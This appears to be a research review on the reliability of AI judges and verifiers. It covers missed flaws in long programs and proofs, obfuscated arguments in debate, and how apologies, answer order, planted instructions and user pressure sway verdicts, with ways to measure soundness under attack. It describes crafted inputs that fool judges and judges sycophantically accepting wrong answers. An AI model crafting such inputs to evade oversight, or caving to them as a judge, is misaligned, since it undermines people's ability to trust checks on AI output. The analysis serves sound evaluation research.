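Bayer and colleagues asked 14 models whether each of 500 C programs had a stated property, such as always terminating. Half of the programs violated the property. Errors on those programs were false acceptances, except for timeouts and unreadable answers, which the study also counted as errors.

Most models confirmed correct programs about equally well at every length, but they missed far more violations in longer programs. Qwen3-32B missed 10% of violations in programs of up to 25 lines and 68% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model tested, missed 8% overall and 22% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. The models answered without reasoning first, so these rates may overstate the problem for judges that reason before answering. A model-based analysis of 1,069 missed violations found that in 44% of them, the judge had overlooked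 the case that triggers the bug. In another 27%, the judge found the bug and then explained it away.

Judges also miss more errors in research papers than in competition proofs. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, had GPT-5.4 mini look for errors in 200 AI-written competition proofs and in 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake. Across eight pooled runs, it found about 90% of the errors in the competition proofs but only roughly 60% of the known errors in the papers. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, found 54% of the errors that expert referees had reported in 16 AI-written proofs of research-level problems, and pooling more runs hardly helped.

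However, a judge can miss the real error and still reject the paper. GPT-5.4 mini reported several errors per paper that matched none of the known ones. Some may be real errors that the authors never mentioned, but a judge that raises this many objections will probably reject many sound papers too.

### Does length matter if the flaw stays the same?

Neither study varies length while keeping the flaw the same. The longer C programs contain different violations from the shorter ones, and those violations may be subtler. The research papers differ from the competition proofs in subject, style and author, and the people who wrote the papers had already missed the errors in them.

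Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025), in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, came closer to testing the effect of length by itself. They moved the same vulnerable lines of code to different positions in files of different sizes, surrounded by related code from the same project, and asked models to find them. The models did worse in larger files, especially when the vulnerable lines were near the end. Splitting files into smaller pieces increased the share of vulnerabilities found by over 37% on average. But the newest model tested was GPT-4o, and the study covered only three kinds of vulnerability.

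*WitnessGym* (2026) tested newer models on a harder task, in which a coding agent must write a test that exposes a bug. In one experiment, all 400 cases had the same type of bug, an inverted condition. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 80% of cases with a short execution context (roughly, the code and program states leading to the bug) and 52% of cases with a long one. All the other agents also did worse on long contexts. But a longer context also gives an agent more intermediate states to reconstruct, so this result doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of steps.

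The best evidence about length alone comes from tests in which models solved problems rather than judged solutions. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that the performance of five models fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. Performance also fell when that information came right before the question.

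Length alone therefore seems likely to weaken judges, but none of these experiments tests a current model's verdicts on the same flawed proof at several lengths. Such an experiment would probably require planting the flaw, and planted errors may not resemble the ones models make. *Hard2Verify* (2025), the source of the competition proofs above, avoids them for this reason.

### What extra steps do to a judge

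Extra steps can weaken a judge even if it reads every step equally well. The following example uses assumed numbers to illustrate this.

Suppose a judge gives each step of a solution a suspicion score. Scores for sound steps follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while scores for flawed steps have a mean of 3. The judge rejects a solution if any step scores above a threshold t, and it must accept 90% of fully correct solutions.

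If Φ(t) is the probability that a sound step scores below the threshold t, then for n steps t must satisfy Φ(t)ⁿ = 0.9. For ten steps, t is about 2.31, and a flawed step scores above it about 76% of the time. The judge accepts a solution with one flaw only if it misses the flaw and raises no false alarm on the other nine steps, which happens about 0.245 × 0.91 = 22% of the time.

With 100 steps, there are more chances of a false alarm, so the threshold has to rise to about 3.07.

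| Steps | Separation | Catches the flaw | Accepts the flawed solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 76% | 22% |
| 100 | 3 | 47% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 24% | 68% |
| 10 | 2 | 38% | 57% |

The last row shows the effect of difficulty. Reducing the separation from 3 to 2 weakens the judge more here than making the solution ten times as long. If the judge instead kept its ten-step threshold for 100 steps, it would accept only 9% of flawed solutions, but also only 35% of correct ones.

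The calculation assumes that the judge's errors on different steps are independent, that the flaw shows in only one step, and that the separation doesn't shrink as the solution gets longer. If the errors were identical across all the steps of a solution, then at any length the threshold would be 1.28 and the judge would accept about 4% of flawed solutions.

The assumption that the flaw shows in only one step may also be wrong. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that errors propagate, so a step can look plausible until its consequences appear. If the flaw showed independently in three of the 100 steps, the judge would accept the flawed solution about 13% of the time instead of 48%. But if long inputs also make each step harder to assess, the true figure could be higher than 48%.

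A small experiment in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) found a similar effect of step count. It altered half of the statements in short logical arguments and had four small models label each statement true or false. As the arguments grew from one deduction to five, the share of correct labels stayed nearly constant, but the chance of labelling every statement in an argument correctly fell.

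Models can also fail on short arguments that need no specialist knowledge. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, gave models abstract logic problems that fit on a few pages. The models often wrote proofs with invalid steps, even though they rejected the same inferences when shown them on their own. This compares writing with judging, so it's only indirect evidence about judges, but it suggests that a model that knows a rule may still fail to apply it in the middle of a longer argument.

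### Hard problems and strong solvers

Difficult problems seem to reduce completeness more than soundness. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems and judge each other's answers, and rated each problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. On harder problems, the judges accepted fewer of the correct answers, but how many wrong answers they accepted showed no clear trend.

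This may be because judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. A judge that gets the problem wrong will reject a correct answer. In the hard set, the judge's reasoning contained this kind of mistake in 39.1% of false rejections.

The solver's strength affected false acceptance much more. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak solvers often contradicted themselves, which is easy to spot, while strong solvers tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, but the pattern matches Iyengar's finding that wrong programs from stronger models pass unit tests more often.

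A more capable judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. On hard mathematics problems, the balanced accuracy of Zhou's judges levelled off at around 65% as their problem-solving ability improved. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested newer models on olympiad proofs and found that much smaller open models came within about 10% of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in balanced accuracy, although the smaller models' verdicts were less consistent.

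Judges can also go wrong by accepting a question's false premise. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes an abstract algebra problem that asked for a proof of a false statement. Human graders gave the invented proofs zero, while model judges rewarded them. On another problem with a false premise, a solver found the error, but Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview deducted a tenth of the marks for dismissing the premise, even though it acknowledged that the solver's insight was better than the problem statement. The judge evidently had enough information to side with the solver but still followed the question. These two examples don't show how often this happens.

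### A judge at the edge of its competence

In Prover-Verifier Deliberation, a protocol that Sedoc and colleagues introduced in May 2026, a judge's approval can lose its value on harder questions. One model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and supports the answer with three to five separately checkable claims. Another model, the verifier, acts as the judge and can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the claim it finds least convincing. The prover must defend a challenged claim or change its answer. If the verifier hasn't accepted or rejected the answer after twelve turns, it counts as rejected.

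The system treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. The table calls these answers "accepted". Coverage is the share of questions with an accepted answer, and precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. The table compares results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert questions from many fields. The last two columns are approximate, calculated from the published coverage, precision and overall accuracy.

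| Questions | Prover / verifier | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy of the rest | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% | 84% | 52% |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% | 54% | 5% |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% | 59% | 27% |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro / GPT-5.5-pro | 75% | 97.3% | 80.0% | 79% | 29% |
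| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% | 23% | 33% |
| HLE | Claude Opus 4.6 / Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% | 69% | 65% |
| HLE | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% | 67% | 39% |

A verifier can have high precision and still accept a substantial share of wrong answers. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the prover and Flash-Lite as the verifier, 97.3% of the accepted answers were correct, mostly because Gemini rarely made mistakes. Flash-Lite accepted about three of Gemini's 11 wrong answers. GPT-5.5-pro, a much stronger verifier, accepted about four of 14 wrong answers. It was better mainly at recognising correct answers, though it also had the advantage of a system that allowed up to six attempts per question.

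The clearest comparison is between the two rows for Sonnet and Haiku, which differ only in the questions. On GPQA, accepted answers were 32 percentage points more accurate than the rest, but on HLE they were 7.1 points less accurate. Sedoc and colleagues think that Haiku could challenge answers only when it had some relevant knowledge, and accepted those it couldn't evaluate.

But Haiku accepted a smaller share of Sonnet's wrong answers on HLE than on GPQA (33% against 52%), which suggests that it didn't become more lenient overall. Its acceptance rate for correct answers fell more, from 84% to 23%. This resembles Zhou and colleagues' finding that difficulty mostly reduces the acceptance of correct answers.

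Haiku's precision as a verifier fell from 84.2% on GPQA to 15.2% on HLE, but much of that drop came from the prover, Sonnet, whose accuracy fell from 76.8% to 20.1%. If Haiku had accepted correct and incorrect answers at the same rates as on GPQA, its precision on HLE would still have been only about 29%. The rest of the drop came from Haiku getting worse at verifying.

The evidence is stronger for a collapse than for an inversion. Even if Sonnet and Haiku answered all 513 HLE questions in the set, a gap of −7.1 points would be about two standard errors from zero. The gap of +4.3 points for Opus and Sonnet would be less than one standard error from zero. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a convincing gap of +27.9 points, but both the prover and the verifier had changed, so the improvement can't be credited to the verifier alone.

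Sedoc and colleagues suggest that a collapsed gap could warn developers, without any ground truth, that questions are too hard for a verifier. But calculating the gap requires knowing which answers are correct, so a developer would need labelled questions of similar difficulty. Without them, a verifier near the limit of its ability may keep accepting answers with no visible sign of trouble.

These results also depend on the prover defending its own best answer. Zhang and colleagues added two stress tests in which they told the prover to defend a wrong answer, and the verifier rejected most of these defences. That is encouraging, but a prover told to argue for a wrong answer may be much less effective than one that has learned what the verifier misses.

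### Flaws that nobody can locate

In the cases so far, a better judge could in principle have found the flaw, but in the obfuscated-arguments problem, even an expert opponent of the argument can't find it.

The problem comes from research on debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. The debaters break a large argument into smaller claims, pick one they dispute, and repeat the process until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to decide. Researchers hoped this would let a judge settle enormous arguments by looking at only a small part of them.

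*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) found, in tests with human debaters, that a dishonest debater could often win by giving a long argument for a false conclusion, in which only a few steps are wrong and neither side knows which ones. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't point to the error, and can at best reply that every step has a small chance of being wrong.

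They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that isn't prime but whose factors nobody has published. A dishonest debater could argue that it is prime by claiming that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one is false would be able to factor the number.

Breaking the argument into more steps makes the error harder to find. If exactly one of 1,024 steps is false, a judge that checks one step at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. For a 90% chance, it would need to check 922 steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of an argument a human could judge can be too long for the AI to write out, even when the AI's own computation is short.

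A dishonest prover benefits because the judge also has to accept honest arguments. Some true claims need long arguments in which almost every step matters, and the judge can't check all of those steps. If it rejects every argument it can't fully check, it will reject some true claims and lose completeness, but if it accepts whenever nobody can identify an error, it will accept obfuscated arguments too. In the earlier calculation, a flaw that looks exactly like a sound step has a separation of zero, so the judge would accept 90% of flawed solutions, the same rate as for correct ones.

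According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, obfuscation also takes the dishonest debater little computation but forces the honest one to solve a hard problem. Newer debate protocols are designed to remove this advantage, but they rely on additional assumptions.

It is uncertain how often this would happen in practice. Barnes and Christiano concede that the RSA argument is easy to recognise as suspicious, because the honest debater can explain that factoring is hard and that failing to find an error therefore proves little. They believed they could construct less obvious versions for all the physics questions they were studying, but Barnes said they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The problem doesn't arise for arguments that are short enough to check completely or that remain correct despite a few errors.

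Someone can make such an argument honestly. Mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years, and the people who wrote them didn't know where the errors were.

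## Why do irrelevant features change a verdict?

There are four main explanations for why an apology at the start of a harmful reply, the order of two answers, or a user's unsupported claim can change a judge's verdict. Judges may learn surface features that usually accompany good answers. Errors may lie close to almost every input because the inputs have so many dimensions. A prompted judge also reads its instructions and the text it assesses as one sequence, with no enforced boundary between them. Finally, training on human preferences may reward agreement. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same judge.

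### Features that usually accompany quality

A model trained to predict labels will use any feature that helps, even one that isn't a reason for the label. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) gives the example of a dataset in which 80% of the safe replies contain an apology. A judge that agrees with the human labels on this dataset may have learned what makes a reply safe, or only that safe replies usually contain an apology.

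Suppose that 10% of the unsafe replies also contain an apology, and that half of all replies are safe. A judge that looked only for apologies would be 85% accurate. A better judge would also weigh the content. If the content of a reply points to "unsafe" by five to one, and apologies are otherwise unrelated to content, the probability that the reply is safe is about 4% without an apology and 62% with one. Both figures are correct for replies drawn from this dataset, but not once someone adds apologies to unsafe replies to get them past the judge.

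*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), a paper on image classifiers, defines a feature as a function f that gives each input x a number, with an average of zero across inputs. If the label y is +1 or −1, the feature is useful when the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is *robustly* useful if that average stays positive even after someone makes the worst small change to every input. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

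To test this, the researchers altered photographs very slightly so that an existing classifier assigned each one to a different, randomly chosen class, and then labelled the photograph with that class. The labels looked wrong to people. The researchers trained a new classifier on only these images and tested it on ordinary photographs from ten classes. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that people can't see but that help to classify ordinary photographs.

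Like the image classifiers, text judges depend on features that predict the label and are easy to change without changing what matters. They differ in that anyone can see a feature such as an apology.

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked four judges to compare models' answers overall and on five separate criteria. A model's style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with its overall score, compared with 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness. This correlation doesn't show that style raised the overall score, because the same judge gave both scores and a good overall impression could have raised the style score instead.

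They also changed one model's answers in a single respect and measured how much its benchmark score fell.

| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Much shorter | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

Tone clearly had a large effect on the verdicts of the judge, GPT-4o-mini. The comparison with factual errors is less fair than it looks, though, because each "wrong" answer was still mostly right. The sarcastic rewrites, by contrast, were deliberately obnoxious throughout, so a user might reasonably dislike them.

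In a cleaner test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant showed 11 judges a reply next to a copy with an irrelevant addition and asked which was safer, so the right answer was always a tie. When the addition was an apology, nine judges favoured the copy. Among those nine, the copy's net win rate (the share of wins minus the share of losses) ranged from 39% to 97% and was highest for GPT-4 Turbo. The two exceptions were Cohere's models. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, and Command R preferred the version without the apology, with a net win rate of −49% for the copy.

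The effect shrank when the judges compared replies from two different models and only one model's replies had apologies added. The largest shift in a model's win rate was then 15 percentage points. Apologies seem to matter most when the judge has few other differences to weigh.

This explanation doesn't reliably predict which features will matter. Besides apologies, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested fake citations and friendly closing offers of help, because both also tend to accompany safe replies. Fake citations usually counted against a reply, and closing offers had small effects in both directions. These results can always be attributed to some other pattern in the training data, but that claim needs checking against the data. A proper test would measure how well each feature predicted the label in a judge's training set, and check whether the most predictive features had the largest effects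 on verdicts.

Researchers also disagree about the original image experiments. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in the way natural ones are. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some altered images use no feature of the data at all and exploit blind spots in one model's weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that there could be other causes. The distinction matters for judges because a feature of the data will probably mislead more than one model, while a blind spot in one model's weights may be absent from another.

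### Errors are close to almost everything

The geometric explanation doesn't depend on what a model has learned. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task with two spheres, one inside the other, in which a classifier must tell which sphere a point is on. In 500 dimensions, their neural network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but they could still find errors by searching for them. On the inner sphere, which has radius 1, the nearest error they found was on average 0.18 away from a random point, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

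For example, suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions. The squares of a point's 10,000 coordinates add up to 1, so any one coordinate of a random point is usually tiny. It is approximately normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01.

Suppose all the errors form a cap, the part of the sphere that a flat cut slices off. The top 1% of a normal distribution starts 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, so the cap starts where one coordinate reaches 0.023. A typical point has a value near 0 for that coordinate, so it needs to move only about 0.023 to reach the cap. Two random points are about 1.41 apart, about 60 times as far. On a sphere in three dimensions, by contrast, a point on the equator is about 1.27 away from a cap that holds 1% of the surface.

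A different arrangement of the errors wouldn't help. By a result known as an isoperimetric inequality, a cap has the greatest average distance from the rest of the sphere of any set of its size. If the errors are scattered in small patches, a typical point is at least as close to one of them. For a classifier with accuracy p in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

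Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The bound rises slowly as accuracy improves. Reducing the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only raises the distance from 0.023 to 0.048. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) also derives bounds on the sphere that hold whatever the shape of the boundary between classes.

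On the sphere, the only way to move errors further away is to make fewer of them. Gilmer and colleagues also conclude that most errors are close to some correctly classified point, so a crafted input can't be recognised by some special property.

They also found a second problem, unrelated to distance. Ordinary training minimises average loss, so it can make a sound classifier unsound while its test results improve. They started a simpler network at a solution with no errors anywhere and continued training it as usual. Its average loss kept falling, but its worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps they could find errors again.

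Real data is less symmetrical than a sphere. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the images but was at an average distance of 6.59 from an image. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was 1.3. The geometry of the data would have allowed errors to be about five times as far away, so it can't fully explain why they were so close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a more recent account of the theory, notes that real data may lie on a structured surface rather than spread evenly over a sphere.

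The argument applies only partly to text. A step of 0.023 on the sphere leaves the true label unchanged, but the size of an edit to a proof doesn't determine whether its label changes. Adding "not" can make a true statement false, while a complete rewrite can preserve its meaning.

A version of the argument does apply to wording, however. Suppose a flawed solution has 100 places where the solver can choose between two equivalent words. It then has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, all equally flawed. If the judge accepts 1% of them, the isoperimetric inequality for strings of binary choices implies that more than half of all versions are within 13 word changes of an accepted one, no matter which versions those are. But the 1% is an assumption, and a judge that has found the flaw may reject every version. The inequality shows why a small share of errors is dangerous, but we can't use it to determine whether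 a judge makes any errors on a given claim.

### Instructions and evidence in one text

A prompted judge receives its instructions, the criteria, the question and the submitted answer as a single sequence of tokens. It doesn't separate commands from data as a database does, which can store a customer's name that looks like a command without running it. Developers mark the boundaries with headings or special markers, but these are part of the same sequence, and the model follows them only as far as it has learned to. A sentence in the answer can therefore affect how the judge applies its criteria, as well as what it concludes about the answer.

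The clearest cases are the planted instructions that Al Masoud and colleagues describe in their survey. In a similar result from Islam and colleagues, models accepted a wrong answer more than half the time when the question simply stated it, but only about 30% of the time when the question presented it as the user's belief, and 24% when the user expressed confidence in it. One possible reason is that a bare statement looks like part of the problem, whereas "I believe" marks an opinion. The bare statement remained the most effective kind of pressure when they tried other wordings.

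Putting everything in one sequence also forces the judge to read one answer before the other. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's comparisons between models, swapping the order of the replies shifted win rates by up to 29 percentage points. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) traced part of this position bias to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Disabling the most important heads reduced the bias by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for heads chosen at random. Disabling heads selected on one benchmark also reduced the bias on others by 51%.

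If the missing boundary is the cause, verdicts should depend on the layout of the prompt, and text that resembles an instruction or a given fact should have more influence than text that doesn't. The missing boundary can't explain the effects of sarcasm or an apology, which resemble neither. Even a perfect boundary wouldn't remove every influence, because the judge has to read the answer to assess it. The shared sequence makes confusion possible but doesn't determine how often it occurs. People often read an exam question and a student's answer on the same page without taking orders from the student. Measuring the boundary's effect would require comparing two judges that differ only in whether the boundary is enforced.

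### Training that rewards agreement

Preference training may teach models to agree. It relies on a reward model learned from people's choices between answers. This model usually treats the probability that a person prefers one answer to another as 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ), where r is the first answer's reward minus the second's.

A small bias among the raters can be enough to change a verdict. Suppose that 60% of the time, raters prefer the answer that agrees with them when two answers are otherwise equal, but they prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one only 55% of the time because errors are hard to spot. Agreement then raises an answer's score by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and correctness raises it by log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. If the two effects add, an incorrect answer that agrees with the rater scores about 0.20 higher than a correct one that doesn't.

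Training can then amplify the difference. With a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal result of training multiplies the odds between two answers by e^(r/β), where r is the difference in their rewards. If β is 0.1, the odds of the incorrect but agreeable answer over the correct one rise nearly eightfold.

Islam and colleagues and *Jagged Judges* both attribute sycophancy to preference training, citing work that Sharma and colleagues first released in 2023. Neither study tests the claim by comparing a model before and after preference training. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on human ratings made wrong answers more convincing, which shows that ratings can reward something other than correctness. But the experiment studied the model that writes the answers rather than one that judges them, and it measured persuasiveness rather than agreement.

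If this explanation is right, models should differ according to how their developers trained them, even when they have similar ability. They do differ widely. Gemini 3 Flash switched to the wrong answer 17% of the time and Mistral Small 4 switched 60% of the time, averaged over the five kinds of pressure that accompanied the question.

Differences like these can also have causes other than preference training. In *Jagged Judges*, the three judges that best resisted challenges were the three that ran with reasoning turned on. Reasoning before each reply may have helped them resist. It would also explain why they changed their verdicts more often on simple repetition, since a new chain of reasoning can reach a new conclusion.

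The results on bare statements also fit this explanation poorly. If the model had learned to please the user, it should have given way more often when the wrong answer was the user's own belief, but it gave way about half as often. A tendency to agree with the user also can't explain why an apology affects a comparison between two replies, where no user has expressed an opinion.

### Where a verdict forms inside a model

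Researchers can examine these effects more directly in open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. As a model reads a text, each of its layers produces a set of numbers called activations. In a technique called patching, researchers run the model on two versions of a prompt, copy some activations from one run to the other, and see whether the output changes. *Beyond Scores* (2026), which studies how judges rate summaries, measures the effect as

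(patched − altered) / (original − altered),

where each term is the model's output in that condition. A value of 1 means that the copied activations fully restore the original rating, and 0 means that they make no difference.

Mukherjee and Sitaram intervened on 41 judges in this way. In the median judge, patching could change the verdict starting 58% of the way through the layers, but the verdict couldn't be read from the activations until 91%. These depths are approximate because the team tested only ten points in each model. Still, in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, patching changed the verdict at an earlier layer than the one where it became readable, so the layers that form a verdict are probably not the ones where it can first be read.

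Mukherjee and Sitaram found a direction in each judge's activations that corresponded to length. Moving the activations along it acted like changing the length of an answer. Removing that direction changed the measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight overcorrection. Moving the activations along bias directions like this one flipped the judge's verdict in about 67% of cases. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) similarly describes scoring biases as directions that can be used to control a judge's scores and to detect bias.

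Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a single direction that carries the judgment. They studied five open-weight models on tasks such as grammar, sentence similarity and preferences between answers. In one example, a model read two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake and rated their similarity at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. They argue that the models compute a judgment in the middle and later layers, and that separate components near the end convert it into a rating or a yes-or-no answer.

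To test this, they copied the activations behind a top rating into a run where the model would otherwise have answered "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, this flipped the verdict in at least 99% of cases on three tasks with enough data. In Gemma-3-27B, it flipped the verdict in 96.8% of cases on sentence similarity, but in only about 1% on logical entailment and on film-style star ratings of reviews.

 

The reviews came from Yelp, where customers rate businesses from one to five stars. Feldhus and colleagues attribute these failures to the final conversion step, but acknowledge that the model's internal judgment could instead differ between formats.

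If a yes-or-no verdict depends on where the activations fall along one direction, anything that moves them along it can change the verdict, relevant or not. That would explain how such different features can all have the same effect. This explanation is still an inference, because these experiments moved the activations directly and didn't show that an apology or a user's objection moves them in the same way.

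Some judges' activations also contain more information about which answer is right than their verdicts reflect. LLMBar's adversarial comparisons pair a good answer with a worse one that looks better. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that 50 judges chose the right answer only 45.6% of the time on these comparisons. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a judge's activations, and it was right 84.6% of the time. Much of the probe's accuracy came from length, since always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% on this benchmark. With length and eight other surface features removed, the probe still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

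Across eight benchmarks, the probe's advantage over the verdict was greatest where length best predicted the human label (rank correlation 0.90). The advantage disappeared on two tasks where the judge scored one answer at a time. These results fit the idea that surface features interfere with a comparison the model could otherwise make better.

However, probes provide only correlational evidence. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish between information that someone can read from the activations, activations that affect the verdict, and information that the judge used. They show the first two but not the third. Likewise, the probes in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) predict which verdicts will change when two answers swap places, in all four judges tested, but this doesn't show that the judges use the signal the probes detect either.

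### Transfer, scale and retraining

The explanations lead to different predictions about whether an input that fools one judge will fool another, and about what a larger model or more training would change.

| Explanation | Transfer to other judges | Larger or more capable judges | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface features | Likely if the training data was similar | Better only if they rely less on those features | Helps with the features that the new data covers |
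| Geometry | Not implied | Slow improvement as errors become rarer | Helps only by reducing errors |
| One text sequence | Likely for text that resembles instructions | No boundary appears, but models may learn to respect one | Improves behaviour without enforcing a boundary |
| Rewarded agreement | Likely if raters had similar preferences | Depends on the training more than the size | Should help if it stops rewarding agreement |

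Weaknesses transfer between judges to some extent. Nine of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's 11 judges favoured apologies, and Mukherjee and Sitaram found that a bias direction from one judge could also shift another judge's score. Geometry alone wouldn't predict this, because two classifiers can each be wrong on a different 1% of inputs. Ilyas and colleagues found further evidence for shared features in images. Of the five types of network they trained on their relabelled photographs, those that learned most were also fooled most often by images altered to mislead the original classifier. For language models, though, we would expect much the same transfer from similar data and similar preference training, and most judges have had both.

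A judge's size doesn't consistently affect how much irrelevant features sway it. In the tie test, apologies influenced Llama 3 70B more than the 8B version (66% against 48%) and GPT-4o more than GPT-4o mini (83% against 76%), but they influenced Claude 3 Sonnet less than the smaller Haiku (46% against 67%). These models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current judges, but they count against assuming that a larger or more capable judge from the same family will be more robust. They also fit an explanation based on what each model learned in training.

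Ilyas and colleagues' work with images gives the best evidence on retraining. They filtered a set of photographs to keep mainly the features that a robust classifier used, then trained a new classifier on the filtered photographs in the ordinary way. It was much more robust than a classifier trained on the originals. Geometry alone can't easily explain this difference, because both sets of images had the same number of dimensions.

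Retraining a text judge can make it less accurate on some tasks. Mukherjee and Sitaram fine-tuned a judge with 24 billion parameters on 3,349 human labels. Its accuracy fell from 71.6% to 56.9% on the safety benchmark, though it rose by 2.5 percentage points elsewhere. They used a standard recipe without adjusting it, so a more careful attempt might have avoided the loss.

Controlled experiments that add an apology, swap two answers or disable an attention head show that these changes alter verdicts, but they don't show which part of a judge's training made it sensitive to them. To find that out, researchers would have to train copies of one model on data that differ only in how often apologies accompany safe replies, or in how often raters reward agreement, and then compare the copies' verdicts on the same inputs.

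## How is soundness against crafted inputs measured?

A developer can measure how a judge handles crafted inputs without knowing why it makes mistakes. The usual test starts with false claims, lets an attacker rewrite or add to them, and counts how many the judge accepts. The attacker can be a person, a program or another model. Developers can calculate several measures from the same counts, and these can give very different impressions of a judge.

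### Four measures from one table

Suppose a judge assesses 100 mathematical solutions, 50 correct and 50 flawed. For each flawed solution the judge rejected, an attacker then submits up to 20 reworded versions that keep the flaw.

| Solution | Original verdict | Result of the attack | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accept | Not attacked | 48 |
| Correct | Reject | Not attacked | 2 |
| Flawed | Reject | Judge rejects every version | 18 |
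| Flawed | Reject | Judge accepts at least one version | 27 |
| Flawed | Accept | No attack needed | 5 |

These counts give four measures:

- Clean accuracy is the share of correct verdicts on the original solutions: (48 + 45)/100 = 93%.
- False acceptance under attack is the share of flawed solutions that the judge accepts in the original or any other version: (27 + 5)/50 = 64%.
- Attack success rate is the share of originally rejected flawed solutions that the attack gets accepted: 27/45 = 60%.
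- Robust accuracy is the share of all solutions on which the judge is right about every version it sees: (48 + 18)/100 = 66%.

Robust accuracy has the same base-rate problem as ordinary accuracy. If only 10 of the 100 solutions were flawed and the judge's error rates stayed the same, its robust accuracy would be 90%, but an attacker could still get 64% of the flawed solutions accepted.

The attack success rate can also mislead, because it leaves out the false claims the judge accepted before the attack. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 replies to harmful requests. Three people had labelled each reply, and the published figures imply that about 270 were harmful. The smallest judge, Qwen2.5-3B, caught 16 of those. Adding harmless text around the replies flipped all 16 verdicts, so the attack success rate was 100%. But this judge had already missed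 94% of the harmful replies, so the attack raised its false acceptance rate by only six percentage points.

"Attack success rate" has a second meaning in research on jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a chat model ignore its safety training. In that research, it is the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a harmful reply. This rate measures how vulnerable the chat model is, but a judge usually decides which replies count as harmful, so the judge's errors affect the result.

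### What one accepted false claim proves

A judge's soundness error is the highest probability with which it accepts any false claim in scope. A single accepted false claim puts a lower bound on this error. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same input, one such acceptance proves that the error is 1.

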